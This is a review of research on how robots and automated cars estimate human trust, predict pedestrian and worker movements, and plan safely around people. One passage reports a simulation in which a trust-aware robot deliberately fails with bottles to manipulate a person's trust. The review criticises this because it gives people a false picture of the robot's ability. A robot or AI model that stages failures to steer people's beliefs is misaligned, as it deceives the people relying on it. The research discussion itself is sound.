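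Azevedo-Sa and colleagues used this method in 2021 to estimate drivers' trust in a Level 3 car. *A General Set-Based Framework for Cognitive State Estimation* (Jeevanandam and Jain, 2026) lists the inputs as eye-tracking signals, how long the driver used the system, how well they did on a side task, and whether the car's alerts were correct, false or missing. The method assumes that errors in the model and the measurements follow a bell curve, and engineers need a good deal of data to estimate that curve for each driver.

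Jeevanandam and Jain (2025), in *A Hybrid Dynamic Model for Predicting Human Cognition and Reliance*, tried to manage with less. They updated trust each second with a short formula:

next trust = a × current trust + b × task difficulty + c

Here a describes how slowly trust changes, b is the effect of a difficult stretch of road, and c is a steady drift. Formulas of the same kind track perceived risk and mental workload. Each driver has a separate threshold for each of the three measures. The model predicts that the driver will use the automation if trust is above its threshold, perceived risk is below its threshold, or workload is above its threshold. Personal thresholds help because people use rating scales differently. A trust of 0.6 is enough for a driver who switches the system on at 0.4, but not for one who waits until 0.7.

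Sixteen people drove a simulated Level 3 car through a city with several construction zones, and could switch the automation on or off. At some junctions, the simulator paused so that they could rate their trust, perceived risk and workload. The researchers did not tell them that the automation could complete the whole route without an error. On average, trust fell in the construction zones. This drop was poor calibration because the car handled the zones without error, though it would have been appropriate for a car that struggles with roadworks.

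When the researchers fitted the model to each driver's whole trip, it matched whether the automation was on or off more than 80% of the time for 13 of the 16 drivers. This result is weaker than it sounds, because the model scored 100% for two drivers without using any of their thresholds. It simply predicted that they would never switch the automation on or off.

In a harder test, the researchers fitted the model to the first half of a trip and used it to predict the second half, for the seven drivers whose data it had fitted best. It correctly predicted reliance more than 80% of the time for four of them, but only 67%, 41% and 36% for the other three. For one of these drivers, reported workload had not changed during the first half, so the model could not learn what affected it.

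Jeevanandam and Jain's 2026 method gives a range of possible states instead of a single best estimate. Suppose the software has narrowed a driver's trust to between 0.5 and 0.8, and the driver then switches on the automation. If this driver has only ever switched it on with trust above 0.65, the range shrinks to between 0.65 and 0.8. When a new observation is inconsistent with every value in the range, the software refits the model at the driver's next self-report.

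Twenty people took part in the simulator test. The researchers excluded two who crashed and three who did not change their reliance in the first part of the drive, and reported results for 14 of the other 15. For 11 of the 14, the estimated range overlapped with at least 75% of the driver's later self-reports. Those percentages appear to rest on only a few self-reports per driver, and a wide range is more likely to overlap. Among the drivers whose estimates overlapped every time, the estimates for one covered 38% of all possible states and those for another covered only 0.4%.

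The researchers also predicted whether the driver would be using the automation up to a minute later. They scored the predictions by how often a randomly chosen moment with the automation on received a higher predicted probability of use than one with it off. Guessing would score 0.5. For predictions a minute ahead, their method scored 0.82 on average, against 0.76 for a standard method that assumes bell-shaped noise and 0.68 for a model that did not use new observations. At 15 seconds the scores were closer (0.74, 0.72 and 0.67), and they varied widely between drivers. The automation never failed in this experiment either, so it did not test the method on the sudden drops in trust that follow a failure. The researchers have not yet used the estimates to change how a car behaves.

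### Planning around a person's trust

Chen and colleagues used an estimate of a person's trust to choose a robot's actions. Their robot arm cleared three sealed water bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass from a table. Each time it reached for an object, the person could let it continue or step in and pick up the object themselves. The person and robot earned points as a team according to the outcome.

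| | Bottle | Fish can | Wine glass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot succeeds | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Robot fails | 0 | −4 | −9 |
| Person steps in | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A person who cared only about points would let the robot take the glass if they thought it had more than a 75% chance of success, because at 75% the expected gain (3 × 0.75) equals the expected loss (9 × 0.25). The threshold for the can is 67%. They would always let the robot take a bottle, because dropping one loses no points. The robot can therefore use the bottles to show what it can do before anyone has a reason to stop it.

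The robot plans with a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a standard way to choose actions when part of the situation is hidden. Here the hidden part is the person's trust, on a scale from 1 to 7. The robot keeps a probability for each level, updates it after each outcome and intervention, and chooses actions that should earn the most points over the whole task. The researchers learned how trust changes, and how it affects interventions, from 222 people who watched videos of the robot online and rated their trust after each step. A model that included trust predicted their interventions slightly better than one that did not, although it also had more adjustable parameters.

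Chen and colleagues then compared this robot with one that ignored trust and went for the most valuable object first. The trust-aware robot started with the bottles and left the glass until last. In an online experiment with 201 people, participants stepped in 54% less often for the can and 31% less often for the glass than with the other robot. In an experiment with a real arm and 20 people, nobody stepped in for the can, and people stepped in 71% less often for the glass. The trust-aware robot also earned significantly more points in both experiments. The researchers did not test a robot that always took the safest objects first, which might have done as well.

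These two experiments cannot show whether the robot calibrated trust or merely raised it. The robot never failed, so any increase in people's trust made that trust more accurate. The researchers addressed this with simulations in which the robot had a 90% chance of breaking the glass. In these, the robot reached for the glass first, because people are most likely to step in at the start, when they trust it least.

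In another simulation, the researchers let the robot fail on purpose. It began with the can to see whether the person would step in. If they didn't, the robot inferred that their trust was high and failed with the bottles so that they would step in when it reached for the glass. Over 10,000 simulated runs, this strategy lost 1.36 points on average, while one that maximised trust lost 1.65. Chen and colleagues conclude that their method calibrates trust, and that maximising trust can make the team perform worse.

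The simulations support the second conclusion better than the first. The robot is designed to earn points, and it adjusts trust only where that helps it earn them. A robot that deliberately drops bottles it can easily carry gives people a false idea of how well it handles bottles. It drops them because the model has a single trust value for the whole robot, which the researchers acknowledge as a limitation. A person with separate levels of trust for bottles and glasses would not need to see a bottle fall. No real participants faced a deliberate failure, and people who discovered that failures were deliberate might stop believing anything the robot did. Chen and colleagues note that people can tell each other what to expect through speech. A robot that could speak or display its confidence could warn people about the glass directly.

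Other researchers have used the same approach for robots that move around a workspace. In *Trust-Aware Motion Planning for Human-Robot Collaboration under Distribution Temporal Logic Specifications* (2023), the planner updates its estimate of trust based on the incidents the robot encounters, how well the robot handles them, and whether the person takes over.

### Repairing trust after a failure

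The apology in the Virginia Tech experiment restored 44% of the trust that the robot had lost in the fetching task and 38% in the counting task. Ratings of the robot's warmth recovered most, returning to the high 70s in the fetching task, while ratings of its competence reached only the low 60s. This is reassuring because the robot had apologized but had not shown that it could now do the job.

Every participant saw the apology, so the researchers could not compare them with people who saw only the failure. Some of the recovery in trust may have come from time passing or from being asked again. Among the five participants with the most negative attitudes to robots, the apology in the fetching task lowered trust further. Among participants aged 18 to 24, trust rose after the apology but soon faded. These groups are too small to guide a design, but the results suggest that the same apology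 will not suit everyone.

The timing of a robot's apology may matter as much as its content. In a simulated office evacuation, Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2015) found that a robot that had made a mistake could repair trust by apologizing, promising to do better or giving extra information when it next asked the person to follow it. The same messages did not work immediately after the mistake.

Unlike an apology alone, an explanation can help people decide when to step in by showing when the failure is likely to happen again. If a robot explains that its gripper slips on wet glass, a worker can keep trusting it with dry bottles and handle the wet glasses themselves. Chen and colleagues cite an experiment in which automatically generated explanations improved both trust and team performance.

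A robot's manner can also raise trust when nothing has gone wrong. In the pilot study *Trust in Autonomous Human–Robot Collaboration*, people solved puzzles with a robot that either offered encouragement and help or answered only when asked. They trusted the encouraging robot more, although the two groups' accuracy did not reliably differ. The groups were small and not fully random, but the result illustrates the risk of using a pleasant manner to repair trust, since people may overtrust a robot that is no better at its task.

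### Following a robot that has already failed

The best-known evidence of overtrust in robots comes from *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2016), by Robinette and colleagues. Twenty-six people, one at a time, followed a robot to a meeting room. The robot guided half of them well and the other half badly, by a roundabout route. While each participant was in the room with the door closed, the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke and a fire alarm went off.

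When each participant opened the door, the robot was pointing towards an exit at the back of the building. Participants could have left the way they had come in, but all 26 followed the robot's directions, including the half who had watched it perform poorly a few minutes earlier.

The researchers then tested more obvious robot failures with a few more people. In one version, the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible exit, and most participants still did not leave the way they had come in.

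The experiment suggests that one recent failure may not stop people from following a robot in an apparent emergency. It is weaker evidence of how much they trusted the robot. The smoke was in the hallway that led back to the entrance, so they had a reason to go the other way even without a robot. They were also in a university study and may have assumed that the researchers would not let a robot lead them into danger. The robot's earlier mistake had delayed them only slightly.

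The sample was also small. All 13 people whose robot had failed earlier still followed it, but the true rate of refusal could be as high as one in five. Because everyone in both groups followed the robot, the experiment cannot show whether the earlier failure made people less willing to follow it.

In follow-up virtual-maze experiments that Robinette, Howard and Wagner published in 2017, people reported much less trust in a robot after it had guided them badly, and those who trusted it less were less likely to use it again. These experiments were not replications, since people navigating a maze on a screen have more time to think and do not face smoke or an alarm. The results may be a better guide to how people choose a navigation aid than to what they do in a fire.

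Salem and colleagues (2015) also found that lower trust need not change behaviour. People rated a faulty home robot as less reliable and less trustworthy than one that worked properly, but the faults made little difference to whether they carried out its odd requests. The request itself influenced them more, including whether they could undo its effects.

A tracker that infers trust from behaviour could misestimate it in both settings. It would interpret the evacuees' obedience as high trust, though some may have obeyed only because they had no better idea. Engineers who train such a tracker on calm, routine work would need to test it under time pressure before letting a robot use it in an emergency.

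## Predicting what a person is about to do

Robots and cars use intent prediction to infer a person's goal or next movement from what they have done so far. An estimate of trust helps a robot judge whether a person will intervene, but not where that person's hand will be a second from now. To predict movement, a camera records the scene many times a second. Software finds the person in each image, links the images into a track, and measures features such as position, speed, posture and gaze direction. A model converts the track into a forecast, which the machine uses to plan its own movement.

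A system can forecast a person's goal, path or awareness. A goal forecast might estimate a 90% chance that a worker will reach for the left-hand bin. A path forecast gives positions over time, such as where a pedestrian will be in three seconds. An awareness forecast estimates whether the person has seen the robot. Getting one forecast right does not guarantee that the others are right. A worker may reach for the predicted bin by a different route than the system forecast, or step in front of a robot because they haven't noticed it.

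### Inferring a goal from movements

People usually move in ways that serve their goals, but not perfectly. Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, describe this with a common formula, the noisily rational model:

P(action | goal) = exp(β × Q) ÷ (sum of exp(β × Q) over all possible actions)

Q measures how well an action serves the goal, and dividing by the sum makes the probabilities add up to 1. The number β sets how strongly the person favours better actions. Every action is equally likely if β is 0, while a person with a very large β almost always takes the best one.

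For someone walking to a known place, Fisac and colleagues calculate Q by adding the length of a step to the distance remaining after it, then negating the sum. Suppose a door is 5 metres away. A one-metre step straight towards it leaves 4 metres, so Q is −5. A one-metre step sideways leaves 5.1 metres, so Q is −6.1. The direct step is three times as likely as the sideways one when β is 1, and 27 times as likely when β is 3.

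Bayes' rule works backwards from the movements to the goal. It multiplies the probability of each goal before the movement (the prior) by the probability of the movement if the person has that goal (the likelihood), then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Suppose a worker is equally likely to reach for bin A or bin B. The software observes three hand movements, each with a likelihood of 0.6 under bin A and 0.3 under bin B:

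Bin A: 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.108

Bin B: 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.0135

Probability of bin A = 0.108 ÷ (0.108 + 0.0135) = 0.89

The probability of bin A was 0.67 after one movement and 0.80 after two. A robot arm that waits for the third movement gets a better forecast but has less time to move away. The forecast also depends on the prior probability of each bin. If the worker takes the next part from bin B four times out of five, the same three movements give bin A a probability of only 0.67.

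The multiplication assumes that each movement is a separate piece of evidence. A fast camera can easily break this assumption by recording the same slight lean of the arm many times. Ten such images, with the same likelihoods as before, would raise the probability of bin A above 0.99.

The software turns a goal into a path by starting from the person's current position, using the formula to give each possible next step a probability, and repeating the calculation from each new position. The result is a map of where the person could be, which widens as the software predicts further ahead. Fisac and colleagues used such maps to fly a small quadcopter around a walking person, and updated β during the flight to measure how well the model was working. Other robots use the inferred goal to assist a movement the person is controlling.

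### Learning from recorded movements

Engineers can also train a predictor on recordings of people, paired with what each person did next. This requires no formula for Q, and the predictor can use cues that are hard to put into one, such as a turn of the shoulders. But it needs many examples and may fail on behaviour that was rare in them. If a factory adds a third bin, an engineer can give a goal-based model the bin's position, whereas a learned predictor may need new recordings.

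Fisac and colleagues cite several earlier systems that learned to predict arm movements, and one that also covered the steps of an assembly task. For an industrial arm, the difficulty is predicting the movement early enough. If a reach lasts 0.8 seconds and the robot needs 0.3 seconds to stop, it must predict the target within the first half-second, when hands on their way to neighbouring bins may still follow almost the same path. Accuracy at the end of the reach is therefore a poor measure of a predictor's usefulness. Gaze and the order of assembly can help the robot identify the target earlier, and so can moving the bins further apart.

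Cars can predict their own driver's behaviour in a similar way, for example by combining mirror checks with steering to anticipate a lane change. Suppose a driver changes lanes in 2% of five-second periods, and checks the mirror in 80% of those periods but in only 10% of the others. A mirror check then raises the probability of a lane change to only 14%, because most checks happen for other reasons. If the car also drifts towards the next lane, which happens in 70% of periods with a lane change and 5% of those without, the probability rises to about 70%.

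In an automated car, the more important question is often whether the driver is ready to take over. Muzahid, Zhao and Wang (2024), in *Survey on Human-Vehicle Interactions and AI Collaboration for Optimal Decision-Making*, recommend using models of human thinking to predict this, with eye tracking and brain signals as possible inputs. They also warn that systems trained to imitate drivers can overfit, meaning they learn the quirks of their training data. They argue for predicting readiness in general terms and do not show how accurately a car could do it.

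### Will the pedestrian cross?

Researchers have tested learned predictors most thoroughly on pedestrians at the roadside. *Joint Attention in Autonomous Driving (JAAD)* (2016) introduced a set of videos filmed from cars, with labels for when each pedestrian started and stopped looking and crossing. Looking matters because, according to *Agreeing to Cross* (2017), pedestrians often make eye contact with a driver where no sign or signal would make the car stop.

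In *PIE*, Rasouli, Kotseruba and colleagues (2019) followed with a larger dataset from Toronto. Their first model identified with 79% accuracy whether people intended to cross, and combining intention with observed motion improved predictions of their paths. York University's *Pedestrian Intention Estimation (PIE) Dataset* lists 1,413 pedestrians who intended to cross, but 894 of them did not cross. Some may have been waiting for the car to pass. Most later work on "crossing intention" predicts whether the person will start to cross, which is closer to the information the car needs.

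*TrajFusionNet+* (Landry and Akhloufi, 2026) describes a recent predictor of this kind. The model uses about half a second of video (16 frames), the car's speed, and a box around the pedestrian in each frame. One part forecasts where the box will move over the next two seconds and how the car's speed will change. Another part processes the images with the past and predicted boxes drawn on them. A third measures the pedestrian's distance and direction from the road, the pavement, nearby vehicles and other people. The model combines the results to predict whether the person will start to cross between one and two seconds later.

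On a consumer graphics card, these calculations take 197 milliseconds, not counting the time to find and track the pedestrian. A car at 50 km/h travels 2.7 metres in that time. A version with simpler image processing takes 88 milliseconds and is almost as accurate.

The table compares this model with PedFormer, a 2023 model whose results Landry and Akhloufi list, and with ADAPT, from *Adaptive Cross-Modal Fusion with Sparse Attention for Pedestrian Crossing Intention Prediction* (2026). Precision is the share of predicted crossings that happened. Recall is the share of actual crossings that the model predicted.

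| Model and test data | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrajFusionNet+, PIE | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| TrajFusionNet+, full JAAD | 0.89 | 0.65 | 0.82 |
| ADAPT, full JAAD | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| PedFormer, full JAAD | 0.93 | 0.65 | 0.46 |

PedFormer has the highest accuracy on JAAD but missed more than half of the people who crossed. Its three figures are consistent only if about 9% of the people in its test crossed. A program that never predicted a crossing would be about 91% accurate on such a test. The figures for TrajFusionNet+ imply that about 18% crossed, so the two accuracies may not be comparable.

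Results for *ACIT* (2025) also show how much accuracy depends on who is in the test. The model scored 70% on a subset of JAAD with 495 people who crossed and 191 who did not. Always predicting a crossing would score about 72%, if the test videos have the same mix as the whole subset. On the full JAAD set, which adds 2,100 people who did not cross, the model scored 89%. According to *TrajFusionNet* (2025), the added people are away from the road, so many of them should be easy to classify.

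### Unfamiliar streets

Most of these scores come from models trained and tested on the same dataset. Gesnouin, Pechberti and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing Cross-dataset Generalization of Pedestrian Crossing Predictors*, trained eleven predictors on one dataset and tested them on another. All eleven did worse when moved between the PIE and JAAD datasets, and some did worse than random guesses that matched the proportion of crossings.

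The predictors' confidence was also unreliable. On the full JAAD set, two of them had almost the same F1 score, which combines precision and recall (0.37 and 0.35). The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 4 points for one and 19 for the other. A car that brakes when the probability of a crossing passes some threshold would therefore behave very differently with each predictor.

Landry and Akhloufi trained one version of their model on PIE and JAAD together, without the car's speed because JAAD gives no numerical speeds. Recall fell from 0.88 to 0.74 on PIE and from 0.82 to 0.62 on JAAD. The missing speed may explain most of the drop on PIE, since removing it from the original model had already reduced recall there to 0.76. It does not explain the drop on JAAD, where the original model's recall without speed was still 0.84. This test was also easier than testing in a new city,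 because the model had trained on streets from both datasets.

*Pedestrian Intention and Trajectory Prediction in Unstructured Traffic Using IDD-PeD* (Bokkasam, Gangisetty and colleagues, 2025) introduces a dataset of about 5,000 pedestrians in dense Indian traffic. Many of the streets have no crossings or signals, and drivers seldom give way. Pedestrians pause, speed up or change direction after starting to cross. The best of eight older predictors had an F1 score of 0.77 on the PIE dataset but only 0.33 on this one. The researchers set aside 70% of the new dataset for training, so the score is probably low because pedestrians on these streets are harder to predict, not just because the streets are unfamiliar.

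Darkness made prediction even harder. Bokkasam and colleagues scored how well each predictor ranked people who crossed above people who did not (guessing scores 0.5). The best predictor's score fell from 0.74 by day to 0.65 at night, and another's fell from 0.65 to 0.51.

*NightSteps* (Takken and You, 2026) tested how well general-purpose chatbots predict whether a person will cross, using 115 two-second night clips from six cities. ChatGPT was right in 79% of the clips and Gemini in 60%, while five people averaged 88%. Only 32 clips ended in a crossing, so always answering "no" would have scored 72%, better than Gemini. Neither chatbot is designed specifically to predict crossings, so the study is more useful as evidence that the clips contain enough information for a better forecast.

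Path predictors need different scores. Researchers often report the average distance between the predicted and actual positions, and the distance at the last moment. If a forecast is off by 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 metres at four successive moments, the average error is 0.5 metres and the final error is 0.8 metres. *DeepUrban* (2026) reports that adding its aerial recordings to training data from the nuScenes driving dataset improved four-second forecasts by up to 44% on these measures. Recordings from the test area also helped, which is a good reason to collect local data before launching a car in a new city.

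Some path predictors produce several possible paths for each person. Bokkasam and colleagues followed a common practice and scored only the best of 20 predicted paths. A car has to act before it can tell which path is right, so this method makes a predictor look more useful than it would be on the road.

### Inferring what a person can see

A worker who walks past a part they need may have changed their plan, or may not have seen the part. A robot that assumes people see everything will wrongly infer a change of plan when the worker just missed the part. *In View or Out of View?* (Fu, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) presents a filter that estimates a person's field of view from their actions and then adjusts the robot's behaviour.

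The filter represents the field of view as a cone in front of the person and starts with several possible angles. After each action, it uses Bayes' rule to raise the probability of the angles that explain the action well. Suppose a robot puts a plate on a counter 40 degrees to one side of where a cook is facing. The cook would see it with a 90-degree field of view, which reaches 45 degrees to each side, but not with a 60-degree one. If cooks fetch a plate they have seen 70% of the time, and walk that way by chance 10% of the time when they haven't seen it, the probability of the wider view rises from 50% to 88% when the cook fetches the plate.

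The robot's ordinary software then proposes its best few actions. For each one, the filter simulates the next few moments and calculates how much of that time the robot would spend in the person's view. The designer chooses whether the filter should favour being seen or staying out of sight. The filter never picks an action that the ordinary software has ruled out, and it leaves the robot's choice unchanged while the estimate of the person's view is too uncertain.

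Fu and colleagues tested the filter with 12 people in two computer games. In one, the player cooked with a robot, and in the other, the player drove through software-controlled traffic. Masks on the screen limited each player's view to 30 or 60 degrees.

| | No filter | Filter keeps robots out of view | Filter keeps robots in view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking: subtasks per player | 3.17 | 5.67 | 11.75 |
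| Cooking: dishes delivered by all players | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Driving: collisions per session | 1.25 | 1.17 | 1.42 |
| Driving: distance (metres) | 1,779 | 1,855 | 1,733 |

Players completed more than three times as many cooking subtasks when the robot stayed in view, and 10 of the 12 ranked that robot best. Part of the gain came from the game's rules, which let players search for an item only after they had seen the robot carrying it. The robot filtered to stay out of view also outperformed the unfiltered robot, so visibility cannot be the only reason for the improvement.

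The driving result is much weaker. The averages for the 12 players correspond to 15 collisions without the filter, 14 with the other cars out of view and 17 with them in view. One fewer collision could easily be chance. The results were clearer for simulated drivers in one type of traffic, where keeping cars out of view reduced collisions from 4.03 to 2.62 per session. Fu and colleagues explain that cars which stayed out of view often sped up and cleared the road. These results therefore do not show that drivers are safer when they cannot see the cars around them.

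The study measured how well people did the tasks but not how accurately the filter inferred their view. The filter assumes that the field of view stays the same throughout a task, although attention shifts all the time. People can also look straight at a robot without noticing it. A factory robot that used this method would need other evidence, such as a worker glancing at it and then changing course, before treating the worker as aware of it.

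### Failures that an average can hide

A predictor can score well overall and still fail when someone is in danger. Suppose a car passes 1,000 pedestrians, and 10 of them step out suddenly from behind parked vans. A predictor that is right about 985 of the other 990 but only 2 of these 10 is 98.7% accurate, yet it misses 8 of the 10 people the car most needs to avoid. Testers can reveal this by reporting results for sudden crossings separately, but they need enough recordings of these rare events.

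Predicting what pedestrians will do is also harder when they are in groups. In one dim Amsterdam clip, Takken and You found that Gemini wrongly predicted that a person standing among several others would cross. Landry and Akhloufi's model measures the positions of only the two other pedestrians who appear largest in the image, so it could miss a parent calling to a child from across the road. In Bokkasam and colleagues' dataset, only about 1,800 of the 5,000 pedestrians were walking alone, so groups are common on those streets.

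People also react to the machine. Fisac and colleagues assume that the walking person ignores the quadcopter, which is reasonable for a small drone that keeps out of the way but not for a car. When a pedestrian and the car influenced each other's movements, every path predictor that Bokkasam and colleagues tested made errors at least twice as large, measured in squared pixels, as when they did not. A prediction can also look correct in recordings only because the car acted on it. If a car predicts that a pedestrian will wait and therefore keeps its speed, the pedestrian may wait only because the car did not slow down. The recording does not show whether the pedestrian would have crossed in front of a slower car.

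Another weakness of goal inference is that Bayes' rule compares only the listed goals. Suppose the worker is reaching for a dropped screwdriver, and each of the three hand movements has a likelihood of only 0.1 under bin A and 0.05 under bin B. Neither bin fits the movements well, but each movement is still twice as likely under bin A, so bin A's probability is again 0.89. Adding "something else" as a third option helps. If it gives each of five possible directions a likelihood of 0.2, and all three options start out equally likely, "something else" gets a probability of 0.88. With the original likelihoods of 0.6 and 0.3, bin A would still get 0.86. The robot still cannot predict where the hand is going, but it can detect that the two-bin forecast is unsafe to rely on.

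## Acting cautiously when a person defies the prediction

A robot that stopped every time a person departed from its forecast would get little done, because people often do so for harmless reasons, but if it carried on as planned, it could hit someone. In 2018, Fisac and colleagues proposed that the robot should keep checking how well its model fits the person's behavior, and allow for a wider range of movements as the fit gets worse.

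### Updating model confidence

Their method uses β, the number in the noisily rational model that sets how strongly a person favours better actions. Researchers usually call β the person's rationality, but Fisac and colleagues treat it as model confidence, the machine's estimate of how well its model explains the person's current behaviour. The difference matters when someone steps around a coffee spill that the robot doesn't know about, because the person is behaving sensibly and the robot's model is incomplete.

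The robot cannot observe β directly, so it keeps a probability for each of about ten possible values. After each movement, it uses Bayes' rule to raise the probability of the values that explain the movement well.

An example with only two values, 0.1 and 5, shows how this works. Suppose a step towards the goal scores 0, a step sideways −0.5 and a step away −1. The model then gives these probabilities:

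| Next step | β = 0.1 (low confidence) | β = 5 (high confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| Towards the goal | 0.350 | 0.918 |
| Sideways | 0.333 | 0.075 |
| Away from the goal | 0.317 | 0.006 |

The robot starts with equal belief in both values, and the person steps sideways:

Belief in low confidence = (0.5 × 0.333) ÷ (0.5 × 0.333 + 0.5 × 0.075) ≈ 0.82

A second sideways step raises this belief to about 0.95. The forecast changes too, because the robot weights each column of the table by its belief in that column. Before the first sideways step, the robot gave a 0.63 probability to the next step being towards the goal. Afterwards, it gives 0.815 × 0.350 + 0.185 × 0.918, or about 0.46. The probability of a step away from the goal rises from 0.16 to 0.26, so the robot must allow for more possible positions.

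With these numbers, the robot loses confidence faster than it regains it. After the two sideways steps, three steps towards the goal would reduce the belief in low confidence only to 0.52.

A long run of predictable behaviour creates the opposite problem. If the person had first taken 20 steps straight towards the goal, it would take 13 sideways steps before low confidence became the more likely value. Fisac and colleagues avoid this by moving the probabilities slightly back towards equal before each new observation, so that old evidence counts for less. If the robot moved them 5% of the way each time, three sideways steps would be enough.

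The robot can't determine from model confidence alone why the person is behaving unexpectedly. The cause might be a spill, an unknown destination or, in an example from Fisac and colleagues, a bee that has flown into the room. The method is simple because the designer doesn't have to list every possible cause. The robot can also use falling confidence as a cue to re-estimate part of its model, such as the person's walking speed.

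### Deciding which plans are safe enough

The robot plans a flight path from its forecast, but it cannot follow that path exactly. Fisac and colleagues' quadcopter planned with a simple model that ignored inertia and wind. Before the flight, a method called FaSTrack calculated the farthest the quadcopter could drift from any planned path. This limit defines a box around each planned position.

For each point on a possible path, the robot adds up the probability that the person will be close enough to collide with a quadcopter anywhere in the box. If the total exceeds a threshold, which was 1% in the demonstration, the robot rejects the point and looks for another route. It replans continually as the forecast changes. A designer could choose a stricter threshold, but a threshold of zero might keep the robot from ever moving, because some probability of collision remains almost everywhere a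 person could go.

The 1% limit applies to each moment, not to the whole flight. Suppose a path has ten moments, each with a 0.8% chance of collision. Each moment is within the limit, but if the ten risks were independent, the chance of at least one collision would be 7.7%. Fisac and colleagues argue that independence is unrealistic, because a person's position at one moment depends on where they were just before. They therefore use the risk of the most dangerous moment, here 0.8%, as the estimate for the whole path. They acknowledge that this estimate errs on the side of optimism, but say that constant replanning reduces the danger.

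The method guarantees that the quadcopter stays within its box as long as disturbances such as wind stay within the assumed limits. Its estimate of the probability that the person enters the danger area around that box is only as accurate as the forecast. The method also assumes that the person does not react to the robot.

The 2018 paper says the robot's paths will be collision-free "with arbitrarily high probability". The journal version, *Confidence-aware motion prediction for real-time collision avoidance* (Fridovich-Keil, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020), adds the qualification "to a good approximation". This is more accurate because the method underestimates the risk of a whole path.

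### The test with recorded walks

Fisac and colleagues recorded 16 people walking once in each of three environments, then replayed the 48 walks to a simulated quadcopter flying toward its own destination. They compared the adaptive robot with two robots that kept β fixed, one at 0.05, which always gave its forecast low confidence, and one at 10, which always gave it high confidence.

| What the robot did not know | Closest distance to the person | Travel time |
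|---|---|---|
| Nothing relevant | Similar for all three robots | Similar for all three |
| A coffee spill in the person's way | Adaptive robot usually stayed farther away | Adaptive robot was faster than both others |
| The last of the person's three destinations | Similar for all three robots | Adaptive robot was several seconds faster than both others |

The method did no harm when the model was complete and helped when the model was missing something, but safety improved only in the coffee spill case. The walkers were recorded and could not respond to the quadcopter, so the test could not show what happens when a person steps aside or is startled. The team also flew a real quadcopter around a person, but only as a demonstration.

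Surprisingly, the robot with permanently low confidence also came closer to people who were avoiding the spill. The researchers don't explain why. One possible reason is that a wide forecast gives each place a low probability. If a person is equally likely to be anywhere in a hall 10 metres square, the chance that they are in any particular 0.6-metre square is only 0.36%, so a robot with a 1% limit could fly anywhere. A robot with a less certain forecast could therefore act less cautiously, unless its designer lowers the limit as the forecast widens.

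### Reachable sets and safety filters

Reachability analysis avoids this problem by calculating every position a person could reach, however unlikely. If the robot stays out of all of them, it does not matter how likely each one is. But the area the robot must avoid grows quickly. Someone who can walk at 1 metre per second in any direction could be anywhere in a circle 4 metres across after two seconds, which is wider than the 3.66-metre room in the quadcopter study.

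Researchers have therefore looked for ways to shrink the set as the robot learns about the person. *A Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Framework for Predicting and Analyzing Human Motion* (2019) treats the person's position and the robot's belief about the person as a single changing state. An engineer can then calculate how long the robot will need to become confident in its model, and have the robot plan cautious movements until then. *Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions* (2022) does the slow calculations in advance for different levels of model confidence, so the robot can look up the right set as its confidence changes.

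*Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference* (Hu, 2026) tested a safety filter that works on a similar principle. A safety filter checks each action that the robot's ordinary software proposes and overrides any that could lead to an accident. In Hu's simulation, a car meets a person crossing the road, who may be on foot, moving at up to about 2 metres per second, or on a Segway, moving at up to about 8. The person may be heading for any of nine places. Once the estimated probability of a Segway falls below 20%, the filter stops guarding against movements that only a Segway rider could make, so the car can pass with a smaller margin.

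In 1,000 trials, the car faced a simulated person trained to cause accidents. It avoided both hitting the person and leaving the road in 94.3% of trials, compared with 77.7% for a filter that ignored what the car could learn. The car also completed its task more often (99.8% against 37.6%). But the simulated person learned to exploit the method by moving ambiguously, which kept the car's belief about the person uncertain.

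Hu then measured how often the filter failed when the car's inference was wrong. Of 20,000 ten-second runs, 438 were unsafe, which certifies with 99.999% confidence that at least 97.34% of such runs would be safe. In 475 runs, the person moved in a way the filter had ruled out, and 338 of these (71%) were unsafe, compared with 100 of the other 19,525 (0.5%). Most of the unsafe runs were therefore among the few in which the car had misjudged the person.

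A stricter filter would reduce the failures, but it would also restrict the car in many situations it already handled well. Hu instead trained a separate program to predict from the starting situation whether the inference would hold. In a separate test, the program rejected 4.67% of situations. Of the 20,000 new runs from situations it accepted, 107 were unsafe, and the certified rate rose to 99.21%. Without this program, the filter had to reject many more situations to reach the same rate.

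Part of this gain comes from excluding the hardest cases. When the program rejects a situation, the car must switch to a more conservative filter or hand control back to the driver. The 99.21% figure does not cover what happens after that, and a driver who gets the controls as someone steps into the road may have little time to act.

The certificate also applies only to people who behave like the simulated one. Hu expects that less aggressive people would not cause more failures, which is plausible, but real pedestrians could do things the simulated one never did. The proof assumes that the filter's actions do not change how the interactions unfold, which is doubtful on a road because pedestrians react to cars.

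### Bounds based on past errors

Hu's certificate relies on conformal prediction, which uses past errors to bound future ones. The method can also bound a person's movements directly. Suppose a robot has made 99 forecasts of where people would be one second later, and recorded how far off each one was. If the 90th smallest error is 0.4 metres, and the next error comes from the same mix of situations, there is at least a 90% chance that the person will be within 0.4 metres of the next forecast position. This works for any predictor, and the errors do not have to follow a bell curve.

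*Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees* (2026) applies the method to collaborative robots. The software uses camera images to predict a bounded region for each of a person's joints, and a safety shield checks the robot's movements against these regions.

The guarantee fails when people start to behave differently from those in the record. Adaptive versions change the bound after each forecast to correct for this. For a target of one miss in ten, the robot might add 9 centimetres to the bound whenever a person ends up outside it and subtract 1 centimetre whenever they stay inside. The bound settles where about one forecast in ten misses. Like Fisac and colleagues' method, this makes the robot more cautious after a surprise, but it uses the size of the errors and needs no theory of what the person wants.

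The adaptive guarantee is usually a long-run average, so it can hold even if the robot is dangerous for a short period. Suppose a robot checks its distance from people ten times a second and comes too close in 1% of the checks. Over an hour, this adds up to 36 seconds, all of which could fall in a single encounter.

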